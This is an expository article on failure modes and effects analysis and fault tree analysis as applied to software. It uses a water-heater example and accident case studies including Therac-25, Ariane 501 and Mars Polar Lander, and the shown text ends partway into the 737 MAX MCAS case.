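# Software failures in safety analysis, and the extension of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to software

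## What FMEA is and how software faults differ from worn parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists the ways each part of a machine can fail, traces how each failure would affect the whole machine, and records what would reveal the failure and what would limit the damage. FMEA is one technique of hazard analysis, which identifies a system's dangerous states, their causes and the measures against them. Engineers developed it for hardware such as relays, valves and pumps. Many machines that can hurt people now depend on software too, and engineers have extended the method to software components. Programs fail in a different way from relays, and much of the argument over the extension concerns that difference.

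### The vocabulary, on a water heater

Suppose an electric water heater has a 150-litre tank and a 3-kilowatt heating element. A small controller reads the water temperature. When the water is too cold, the controller sends current through the coil of a relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet. The coil pulls two contacts together, and mains current flows through them to the element. At 60 °C the controller cuts the coil current, a spring separates the contacts, and heating stops. Two other devices work without the controller. A thermal cut-out, a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, breaks the mains circuit at 85 °C, and a relief valve lets out excess pressure.

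A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the element staying on in a full tank of hot water. A *fault* is a defect in a component, such as relay contacts roughened by years of sparking, and it may go unnoticed for a long time. A *failure* is an event. For example, the rough contacts weld together, and the relay does not open when the coil current stops. The *failure mode* is how the component misbehaves as seen from outside, in this case "stuck closed".

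The *failure effect* is the consequence of the failure, and analysts record it at several levels. Locally, the relay keeps passing current. One level up, the element keeps heating. At the level of the whole heater, the water gains about 17 degrees an hour and would boil in a little over two hours if nothing stopped the heating.

Failure modes are easy to confuse with their causes. The Society of Automotive Engineers' *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001) separately defines the mode (how the part fails), the cause (why it fails) and the mechanism (the process that leads to the failure). How a failure is classified also depends on which part of the system is being analyzed. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a fuel valve that cannot open. This is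 a failure mode for the valve's designer, the mechanism behind a loss of flow for the designer of the fuel subsystem, and an effect for the designer of the actuator that moves the valve. An analyst therefore has to choose the level of the system to analyze before filling in the FMEA table.

The meaning of "fault" also varies among authors. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the word broadly, so that it includes a working relay closing at the wrong moment because something upstream signaled it to. The narrower sense, a defect in a component, is more useful for comparing hardware with software.

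### Where FMEA came from, and its steps

The US military issued a procedure for this kind of analysis in 1949, but SAE dates formal methods to the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry began to need them to meet its safety and reliability requirements. SAE published one of the earliest civil procedures in 1967. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. NASA therefore turned away from such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

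The Viking, Voyager, Magellan and Galileo spacecraft all went through a version of FMEA, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Failure Modes, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*. FMECA is a variant in which analysts also rank each failure mode by its severity and probability. The laboratory argued that without a formal procedure, the soundness of a design would depend on the experience and rigour of many individual engineers.

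The classic statement of the procedure is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers usually cite by its number, MIL-STD-1629A. It covers hardware, and its scope clause excludes software. The Department of Defense withdrew it in 1998, as part of a turn towards commercial standards, but NASA still bases its guidance on software FMEA on the same eight steps:

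1. Define the system: its functions, its expected performance and what counts as a failure.
2. Draw block diagrams that show how the parts depend on one another.
3. List the potential failure modes of each part and interface, with their effects on the part, the system and the mission.
4. Judge each mode by its worst potential consequence and give it a severity category, from catastrophic (death, or loss of the aircraft or ship) down to minor (an unscheduled repair).
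5. Note how an operator would detect the failure, and any compensating provision, meaning a design feature or operator action that limits its effect.
6. Identify the design changes or other actions that would remove the failure or control the risk.
7. Work out what else those changes would affect.
8. Document the analysis, including the problems that design could not correct.

The Department of Defense required analysts to consider at least six failure modes for each output: it comes too early, does not come when due, is intermittent, does not stop when due, is lost during operation, or is degraded. Analysts also consider each failure alone, assuming everything else works.

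### Three rows for a relay

Here is how the heater's relay might look on the worksheet.

| Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Detection | Compensating provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck open | Contacts stay apart when the coil carries current | Water stays cold; no danger | Cold tap; no temperature rise after the "on" command | None needed for safety |
| Stuck closed | Contacts stay together after the coil current stops | Water heats past 60 °C towards boiling | Temperature keeps rising after the "off" command | Thermal cut-out at 85 °C; relief valve |
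| Slow to switch | Contacts part a second or two late, with more sparking | Negligible overshoot now; faster wear, which may end in welded contacts | None in normal use; a timing test at service | Cut-out and relief valve, if the contacts weld |

The same cheap part is a nuisance in one failure mode and a danger in another, and only tracing each mode to its effect on the system shows which is which. The two-second delay in the third row adds about a hundredth of a degree to 150 litres of water, but in a machine that tolerates less delay, it could be the worst of the three failures.

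The second row depends on the cut-out working, which exposes a weakness in the one-failure rule. Suppose the cut-out jammed years ago. The heater still works normally, so nobody notices, and the jam does no harm until the relay welds. The Department of Defense therefore required analysts to consider a second failure on top of any failure that nobody could detect. If the failed part was a safety device, they also had to assume the condition it guards against. A competent analyst would give the cut-out its own row and probably ask for a way to test it.

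*Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance*, a joint study by Betancourt, Birla and other US and French nuclear safety researchers, gives several reasons why FMEA works so well for a relay. Basic electrical parts have few failure modes. Engineers know those modes from experience, because the technology changed slowly enough for operating records to build up, and manufacturers often publish the modes with their frequencies. Designers could also stop using types of component that had failed in unpredictable ways. The effects of a failure travel along wires and printed tracks, so an analyst can trace most of them on the circuit drawing.

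The analysis still requires careful thought. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn of "mistaking form for substance", where a team fills in the columns without really thinking, and they doubt that a single analyst can survey a complex system correctly.

### The reverse search: fault tree analysis

FMEA works forward from a part to the consequences of its failure, while fault tree analysis starts from one undesired event and works backward in small steps to its possible causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through the example of a tank that a pump fills in 60 seconds. A pressure switch should then open and cut the current to a relay, which stops the pump. If the switch sticks, a timer should cut that current instead.

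The undesired event is that the tank bursts. This can happen if the pump runs for more than 60 seconds, which means that the motor has power and so the relay contacts have stayed closed. The tree branches here. Either the contacts have jammed, welded or corroded shut, or the relay coil is still receiving current. The second branch requires both that the pressure switch has stayed closed and that current is still reaching it after the timer should have stopped the flow.

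The analyst uses the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The welded relay is a cut set by itself. The timer does not protect against it because the timer acts on the coil's current, and the weld is in the contacts.

A fault tree handles combinations of failures well, while FMEA mostly leaves them out. But a fault tree covers only the event at its top and the causes the analyst thought realistic, whereas an FMEA covers every part, whether or not anyone suspects it. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using backward and forward methods together. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out fault tree analysis for the US nuclear regulator, and the method has since spread widely. Ruijters and Stoelinga, who survey more than 150 papers on it, mention its use for power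 plants, aeroplanes, data centres and web shops.

### Random and systematic failures

The relay's contacts weld because sparks have worn them. Engineers call this a *random failure*, meaning one that comes from wear or chance physical damage. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a large enough number of relays gives a failure rate. An FMEA can use such rates to produce numerical results.

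Stamatelatos and colleagues show this with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. From experience, 90% of the failures are "open" failures, which do no harm while the other amplifier works. Another 5% are short circuits, which disable the whole system, and the remaining 5% are other modes that the analyst cautiously treats as equally serious. Each amplifier therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling the system by itself, and the probability that a single failure does so is 2 in 10,000. If the analyst had assumed that every amplifier failure disables the system, the result would have been ten times higher.

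A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and it recurs whenever its trigger recurs. Hardware can fail this way too. If the heater's designer chose a relay too weak for a 3-kilowatt element, every heater of that model has the same defect. Betancourt and colleagues argue that such mistakes played a small part compared with wear in old hardwired equipment, because the circuits were simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

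Software has only systematic failures. A program's logic does not wear out, although the computer running it can. NASA describes software as "either functional or already broken (but no one knows it)". If a system fails because of its logic, Betancourt and colleagues write, the defect was there from the start and lay latent until some combination of inputs, surroundings and internal state triggered it.

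Suppose the heater's controller takes a reading every three minutes, in whole degrees, and its program contains the instruction "if the temperature equals 60, switch off". The programmer should have written "equals or exceeds". The water warms by less than a degree between readings, so the controller reads 58, 59, 60 and switches the heater off, every day for years. Then electrical interference wipes out the one reading of 60. The controller reads 59 and then 61, but never 60, so it keeps heating the water.

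Nothing has worn out, although the failure looks random to the user because nobody can predict the interference. A new controller of the same model would do the same under the same conditions, and a thousand hours of testing without a lost reading would not have exposed the mistake. The repair also differs, because a new relay starts to wear as soon as someone installs it, whereas correcting the code permanently removes that defect from every heater that receives the correction.

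### Why a second computer may not help

The usual protection against random failure is duplication. With two relays in series, either can cut the current, so the water overheats only if both stick closed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking in a given year, and the two fail independently, the chance that both stick that year is 1 in 1,000,000.

The weak point is the word "independently". Two relays from the same bad batch may weld in the same month. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several supposedly independent parts from one cause, and Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to suspect it wherever a cut set consists of identical components. The most common way to put a number on it, they note, is the β-factor model, in which β is the share of a part's failures that strikes its twins as well. With a failure probability p for each of two parts, the probability that both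 fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If β is one tenth and p is 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times higher than in the independent case, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

The heater could also have two controllers, one for each relay, both running the program with the faulty instruction and reading the same sensor. If a chip burns out in one controller and leaves its relay closed, the other still switches the heater off at 60 °C, so the duplication works. If interference wipes out the reading of 60, neither program switches the current off. For this defect β is in effect 1, and the second computer adds no protection. Separate sensors might prevent the failure, since one controller could still receive a reading of 60, but that would depend on chance, and the defect would remain in both copies.

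A backup of a different kind does protect against a shared defect. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this diversity. The heater already has such a backup in its thermal cut-out, which contains no program and bends at 85 °C whatever the controllers do. An analyst who sees "second computer" in the compensating provisions column should therefore find out what software it runs before counting it as protection.

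## Why safety analyses leave software out

Safety analyses often leave software out, and then nobody can check what program a second computer runs. An FMEA of the water heater could cover the relay, the sensor, the cut-out and the relief valve without anyone reading the instruction "if the temperature equals 60, switch off". Engineers leave software out for ordinary reasons, most of them sensible in some other setting. They need not believe the program is perfect, but the worksheet looks the same as if they had assumed it was.

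Accident investigations are the richest source of evidence on why safety analyses leave software out. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004) compared the official reports on five accidents between 1996 and 1999. An Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander on arrival at Mars, a Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit, and controllers lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory for four months. Leveson found complacency about software in all five. In each case the software ran but did something wrong.

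### "Failure" read as breakdown

Ground rules can exclude software before an analysis begins. NASA's *Flight Assurance Procedure* (1996), written for spacecraft and instruments at the agency's Goddard Space Flight Center, excluded software analysis from FMEA, as the Department of Defense had done in 1980. The procedure still covered the effects of failures at software interfaces, including interfaces between software and hardware.

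The exclusion makes sense if "failure" means that something breaks. Code does not break, so it gets no rows.

The usual assumption that everything outside the item under analysis works also keeps software failures from re-entering the analysis. A typical ground rule is that all inputs to the item, including software commands, are present and at their nominal values. This is harmless for hardware because the analyst drops the assumption for each part in turn. For example, the analyst assumes the sensor works when filling in the relay's rows, then considers the sensor's failures in its own rows. If the software has no rows, the analyst never drops the assumption that its commands are correct.

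But a relay in perfect order heats the water as dangerously as a welded one if the controller never cuts the coil current. *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* notes that software can be reliable, in the sense that it executes its instructions correctly, and still act unsafely. Under Goddard's clause about interfaces, an analyst could have written "coil current continues past 60 °C" and traced the effect without reading any code. That would have exposed the hazard, but not the faulty instruction behind it.

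The same view of failure can shape a whole programme. The Ariane 5 investigators, whom Leveson quotes, described a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures", in which a backup unit was the natural protection.

### Calculations that need a failure rate

Even when the ground rules include software, having to quantify the likelihood of failure is another obstacle. NASA's *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, an undated Goddard draft, covers software as well as hardware, and one of its examples of a failure mechanism is a program that cannot handle its input values. The team has to rate the likelihood of every cause of failure from 1 to 10, and the draft defines each rating by a failure rate. A 6, for instance, means fewer than 100 failures in a billion hours, or a probability below 0.5% during the mission.

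A relay manufacturer can often supply such a figure, but nobody can look one up for the heater's faulty instruction.

Leaving the cell empty is more honest than inventing a number, but a total of the remaining numbers can be misread. For example, the probability that two relays both stick closed is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Reading that figure as the probability that the heating will not stop treats the program's failure probability as zero, because leaving an event out of a sum has the same result as entering it at zero.

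A missing failure rate is less of a barrier under Goddard's current handbook, *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), which allows analysts to estimate likelihood by qualitative judgement when they have no failure data. The handbook still excludes as "non-credible" any failure mode with a likelihood of 0.1% or less, but a mode also counts as credible if it is a plausible risk. Analysts can therefore include a software fault without a failure rate if they judge it plausible.

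### Trust from tests and earlier use

Engineers rely a good deal on a program's past behavior when judging whether a software fault is plausible. This approach suits relays, because if a thousand have lasted ten years, the next one from the same production line will probably last too. A program's record is a guide only to the extent that the conditions repeat. Leveson goes further and writes that a program's safe use in another environment "provides no information about its safety in the current one". This seems too strong, since code given the same inputs in the same internal state will do the same thing again. But engineers moving a program to a new machine rarely know that the inputs will be the same.

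The Milstar loss shows how a good record can make a team less careful. The Titan programme office regarded the software of the rocket's Centaur upper stage as "mature, stable" and free of past problems, and since 1994 it had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing. For the April 1999 launch, an engineer entered a wrong constant for a filter in the guidance software, and the filter reduced the measured roll rate to zero. The preflight simulation did not test the constant, and the independent checkers used default values instead of the flight values.

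The project's risk analysis had considered only problems from earlier launches, so it rated the preparation of these constants as low risk. In flight, the stage lost control of its attitude and used up its thruster fuel on attempted corrections. The earlier successes were evidence about the constants engineers had entered for those flights, but very little evidence about a new number typed in by hand.

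Mars Climate Orbiter had a similar history, according to its developers. The software that calculated the effect of small thruster firings came from an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor, and technical managers accepted the argument that it was "just like" the old one. The new spacecraft had different thrusters, so the team replaced the thruster equation. The old equation had contained a factor of 4.45, which converts pounds of force to newtons, but nobody noticed it and the new equation left it out.

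Testing gives people the same kind of confidence and has a similar limit. Tests can verify only "a tiny sample" of what a program might do, according to *Can Software Benefit from Product based Evidence of Reliability?*, and they often concentrate on normal operation. They can also share a mistaken assumption with the design. Hardy (2012), in *Software and System Safety*, describes two small research satellites, launched in November 2000, whose software had to switch a set of latching relays. These relays need only a short pulse of current, but the program supplied current continuously. The relays heated up, their insulation degraded, and a short circuit disabled the main radio receiver. The specification did not mention pulses, and the ground tests missed the mistake because the test software sent them, as the relays required.

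An analyst looking at the burnt relay alone would have seen an ordinary hardware failure.

### A strict process in place of an analysis

Many safety standards address the dangers of software by regulating how people write it. *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis* (McDermid, 2002) explains that the usual analyses do not suit systematic failures, so the profession chose to rely on development processes that make mistakes less likely. Standards generally grade these processes by safety integrity level (SIL). The more risk a function has to control, the more demanding the methods for specifying, reviewing and testing it.

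In the 1990s, standards writers had few alternatives. *A Study on Hazard Analysis in High Integrity Software Standards and Guidelines* (Ippolito and Wallace, 1995) surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It listed seven documents that treated software hazard analysis as a separate subject, three of them drafts or interim versions. It found that only three of the techniques it examined had been used specifically for software hazards. These included software fault tree analysis but not software FMEA. The study judged all three techniques to be "relatively young and untried for software".

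Defenders of this approach expect mistakes everywhere in the code and have limited time to look for them, so they look hardest where the consequences are worst. If they assumed that a good process yields perfect code, as a critic might claim, they would have no reason to ask for more rigour where a mistake could kill someone. To set the level of rigour, somebody also has to ask what would happen if the function failed, which is already an analysis of effects.

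NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a chapter of the agency's software engineering handbook, applies the same principle. A software function that controls a hazard usually needs no rigorous analysis if two mechanical controls also guard against that hazard. Software that operates several of the safeguards against one hazard needs much closer study. By this standard, the heater's program would rightly be a low priority for analysis, because the cut-out and the relief valve work without it.

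The weakness of this reasoning is that a level sets how carefully programmers must work but does not identify which behaviour would be dangerous. I would not call the reasoning an assumption that software always works.

 A strict process checks the code against its requirements, and if the requirements leave something out, the code can pass every check without it.

McDermid also reports an analysis of about 550,000 lines of code from the C-130J transport aircraft, all developed to DO-178B, the civil aviation software standard of the time. Analysts initially found around 50 anomalies that might have been critical to safety, or about one in every 11,000 lines, and the developers removed them in later versions. That density is low, but finding the anomalies took a separate analysis, even though the code had been developed under a good process.

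### Work that falls between two teams

On many projects, safety analysts know the hardware and programmers work in another group, so each group can reasonably assume that the other is taking care of its own subject. Hardy suggests that many analysts may not know how to include software in a hazard analysis, and that their reviewers may not know what to look for. Leveson says that software engineers almost never learn the principles of safe design. Neither gives figures, but Mars Polar Lander is a clear example of what can happen.

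Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and the software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the ground, but the software requirements did not mention this. Test results about the sensors did not reach every designer who needed them, and apparently nobody at the reviews of the engine control software knew about the false signals. The cause of the loss is not certain, but most likely the software treated a false signal as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres up.

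Some data suggest that this kind of gap is common. Leveson cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that affected safety arose most often from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. Programmers working alone and analysts who know only the hardware are poorly placed to find either kind of error.

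### The computer drawn as one box

Even a team that includes software may give it a single box on the block diagram. This is reasonable early in a project, since nobody has designed the inside of the box yet, and Lindsey lists the "black box" as one legitimate level of analysis. The danger is that the team then lists only one failure mode for the box, "computer fails", which most people picture as a blank screen.

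After the loss of Mars Polar Lander, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory produced a hazard analysis that listed specific hardware hazards for each phase of the landing, such as a ruptured propellant line or the premature shutdown of the descent engines. For the software, it listed only "Flight software fails to execute properly", repeated for every phase. Leveson compares this to replacing all the hardware entries with "Hardware fails to operate properly". An entry such as "software shuts down the descent engines too early" would have given the designers something specific to prevent.

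NASA's handbook avoids the single entry "computer fails" by separating what software must do from what it must not do. Deploying a solar array is an example of both, because the spacecraft needs the power in orbit but an array that opens during launch is a hazard. The entry "computer fails" tends to suggest only that the array doesn't open when it should.

Analysts can also count a box as a safeguard without examining it. In January 1995 an X-31, a US research aircraft, crashed in California after ice in its airspeed probe gave the flight control computers false data. Rockwell and NASA had both analysed large errors in the probe but, according to Hardy, assumed that the flight software would respond by using its backup mode. Instead, the control system configured itself for a lower speed and the aircraft went out of control. The pilot ejected and suffered two fractured vertebrae. The investigators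 also found that the analysts had confused probability with severity, treating a loss of air pressure data as less serious because it was unlikely.

### What the standards now require

Goddard has reversed its 1996 rule. The handbook that Lindsey prepared took effect in August 2024 and is due for revalidation in August 2029. It offers five approaches to FMEA, each of which can be applied to hardware or software, and it includes software design defects among the causes of failure. It also specifies how far into a program the analysis should go. At one level of detail, for example, the analyst stops at the first code that makes a decision or starts an action. NASA lists the handbook as active but not mandatory.

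In its software handbook, NASA asks for a separate software safety analysis whenever a software function appears in a hazard report as a cause or a control. NASA's reason is that a standard system hazard analysis rarely covers the details of the software well enough. Software FMEA can serve as the method, though usually alongside other analyses. In Europe, the space standards body ECSS has analysts treat software only by function, at every level of the system, and examine its reactions to hardware failures in a separate study.

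Outside the space industry, the picture is mixed:

- **IEC 60812**, the international standard for FMEA in general, includes software in the scope of its 2018 edition.
- **ISO 26262**, for road vehicles, requires a safety analysis of the software architecture in its 2018 edition.
- **IEC 61508**, the general standard for electronic safety systems, relies mainly on safety integrity levels. Its 2010 edition also lists failure analysis among the techniques for assessing software.
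- **ARP4761A**, which SAE published in December 2023, guides the safety assessment of civil aircraft and their systems. That assessment determines how critical each piece of software is.
- **DO-178C**, the successor to DO-178B, then sets the development and verification work for software at that level, from A for the most critical to E for the least. It does not require an FMEA of the code.

An aircraft maker can therefore meet the aviation standards by thoroughly analyzing the effects of each function's failure, without analyzing how a particular module might cause it. A car maker has to analyze the system at least one level deeper.

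### How common the omission is

Leveson writes that hazard analyses often "simply omit software" and that the rest tend to treat it superficially. This is an expert's judgement, and the review gives no count of the analyses behind it. The five accident reports are firmer evidence, since all of them criticised the analysis of hazards or of critical components. But they contain too little detail about the projects' safety programmes to show how many teams left software out and how many analysed it badly. The Ariane 5 and Mars Climate Orbiter teams both seem to have done some analysis of which components were critical.

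Hardy draws on a much larger collection of hundreds of accidents and incidents involving software, and says that safety analyses have historically focused on hardware. The paper illustrates this with selected cases and gives no proportions. Both collections also contain only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often teams leave software out and have no accident, or how often a good analysis prevents one.

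Ippolito and Wallace surveyed documents, and note that hazard analysis traditionally "did not necessarily involve an analysis of software". Their list shows that some customers were already asking for one, including the US military, whose system safety standard MIL-STD-882B called for hazard analysis of software requirements, design and code. The next edition moved the separate software tasks into the analysis of the whole system, so the absence of a software heading is weak evidence that software was left out.

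A reliable estimate of how often safety analyses leave software out would require sampling hazard analyses from ordinary projects, including projects that never had an accident, and counting how many of the analyses trace a wrong software output to its effect on the machine.

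## Accidents in which the software was assumed to be correct

A few accident investigations record in detail what the safety analysts wrote down and what they left out. The analysts for the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, stated in writing that they had excluded software errors.

### Therac-25: the first analysis

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) put the Therac-25 on the market in late 1982. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable carried the target and filter for X-ray treatment and the magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable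 in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which blocked the beam unless the equipment was in place. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of that protection. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that a single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the code of an even older machine.

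AECL's first safety analysis, in March 1983, was a fault tree based on three assumptions:

1. Testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis did not include any that remained.
2. Programs do not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
3. When a computer executes a program wrongly, the cause is faulty hardware or a random disturbance from alpha particles or electromagnetic noise.

The second assumption is true, but together the three assumptions meant that the analysts treated the computer as another piece of electronics. The fault tree did include computer errors, with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for "Computer selects wrong mode". AECL justified neither figure.

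Given the assumptions, these numbers can only be the chance that an electronic fault would make an error-free program malfunction. But a reader who saw the tree without the assumptions would take 4 × 10⁻⁹ as the chance of the wrong mode from any cause. No testing could have supported a figure that low. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, meaning hours of use. Even without a single failure, that many hours would show only, with 95% confidence, that the program failed less than about once in 900 hours under similar conditions.

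### The overdoses and the search for a hardware cause

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, patients received massive overdoses, and some died. The first was in Marietta, Georgia, where the hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. The physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not.

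Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators usually did because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. This happened repeatedly until the machine required a full reset. An AECL technician later estimated the patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

AECL suspected a faulty microswitch, one of three that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they redesigned the position signal so that one bad switch could not give the computer a wrong position. AECL told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". In its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL admitted that it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error is more likely,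 because the machine's behaviour and the injuries resembled those in a later accident that AECL attributed to software.

The investigation followed the same reasoning as the fault tree. Engineers who believe that only hardware makes a computer go wrong will look for a bad switch, and if they can't find one, they can still suppose that it failed briefly and recovered. After a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose in March 1986, AECL again said that an overdose was impossible and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. Nobody found an electrical problem, and the hospital put the machine back into service. A software fault was found only after the machine overdosed another patient four days later.

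The program had a race condition: parts of it shared memory without properly coordinating their access, so the machine's behavior could depend on exactly when the operator pressed certain keys. Thousands of hours of use had not exposed this fault because the operator had to act within a very narrow window of time. A different software fault caused the January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington.

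The Therac-20 contained the same software error that led to the Tyler deaths, but it injured nobody because its hardware interlocks blocked the dangerous beam. Nobody recognised the error in the older machine until after the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner conclude from this comparison that safety is a property of the system that uses the software, not of the code alone.

### Therac-25: the second analysis

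In February 1987 the FDA declared the machine defective, and AECL, on instructions from the US and Canadian authorities, told hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment. The suspension lasted until August. The final modifications included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects too much radiation, and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator had asked for one that November, but AECL had not fitted it.

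The FDA also required a new safety analysis. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes that analysis, which consisted of an FMEA, fault trees and a code inspection.

In the FMEA, the analysts treated any combination of software faults as one event and did not ask how or why the software might go wrong. If software started a failure, they did not count on any other software to limit the damage. Leveson and Turner call this reasonable and conservative. It follows the same logic as the advice on identical computers, since a program that has just made a mistake cannot be relied on to detect it.

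For the fault trees, AECL assigned every software event a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the program's history. If the 1983 figure for selecting the wrong mode was also per hour, which the article does not specify, the new figure was 25,000 times higher. AECL acknowledged in its report that the results of many trees depended on the rate it chose. Leveson and Turner object that assigning one rate to every kind of software error is like assigning one rate to every kind of failure in a car.

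That objection is fair, and the new number had little scientific basis, but it was still much safer to use than the old one. A hazard that only software guards against looks tolerable at the old figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹ but alarming at 10⁻⁴, so engineers now had a reason to add protection outside the program.

AECL then hired an outside consultant to inspect the code for the functions involved in the most serious hazards in the FMEA: beam scanning, energy selection, beam shut-off and dose calibration. The consultant judged the shut-off and calibration code straightforward and found no way for it to malfunction. Leveson and Turner doubt that anyone could be so sure about a program with this design. The consultant found no improper path through the scanning and energy selection code either, but had little confidence in that result because the code was complex and used many variables, and time for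 the inspection was limited.

Because the inspection could not give enough confidence in the code for those two functions, AECL fitted them with interlocks independent of the computer. These were the most important of ten hardware changes recommended in the analysis, which were due to be completed by mid-1989. The inspector had used the FMEA to decide which code to examine, but the FMEA had not identified any faulty code.

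### Ariane 501: a detailed check and an identical backup

The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket did analyse their software for faults, in one respect very closely. The rocket measured its position and movement with an inertial reference unit, and a second unit with identical hardware and software ran as a standby. On the first flight, in June 1996, both units stopped about 37 seconds after the engine start sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the failure from the wreckage, flight data and simulations.

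The Ariane 5 software tried to convert a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and was too large. The software came from Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation helped to align the inertial reference unit before launch and had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the project had kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

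During development, engineers had examined every operation that could raise an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program, and found seven variables whose conversion could raise one. To keep the processor's load below 80%, they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin would keep those values small. This held for horizontal velocity on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

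The rocket might have survived one wrong estimate, but the specification required the unit to report any exception, store a record of it and shut down its processor. That rule suits random hardware failures, but here the standby had already stopped for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

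The rule had switched off two units that had no physical fault. According to the board, the project had taken the view that "software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault", and the board had reason to believe that other parts of the Ariane 5 software were based on the same view. The board favoured assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct.

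Simulations of the whole flight used software in place of the real inertial units, a decision dating from 1992. The board concluded that a ground test of the real unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the failure.

The European Space Agency accepted all the recommendations. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the corrections, which include turning off the alignment function after lift-off, no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault, and testing the units with real trajectories. The agency also promised to re-examine all the rocket's software and review how it handled double failures. The board had asked the project to reconsider which components counted as critical, this time taking into account failures caused by software.

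Not everyone accepted that this was a software failure. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, puts the loss at about 370 million dollars and a year's delay, and blames the engineering of the whole system. On this view, the programmers correctly implemented a specification that left out the conditions of the new rocket. The disagreement is partly about labels, since the board also stressed that the trajectory was missing from the specification, but it affects where an analyst should look. An analyst can see from the code that the conversion fails above 32,767, but must know the trajectory to tell that the value will exceed that limit. Regulators have argued that FMEA could not have found the Ariane fault, and a later section discusses this claim.

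### Boeing 737 MAX: software that met its specification

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

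Early in the design, Boeing carried out a functional hazard assessment to rate how serious it would be if each function were lost or acted wrongly. It rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing needed an FMEA and a fault tree only for a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" condition, so it did neither for this one.

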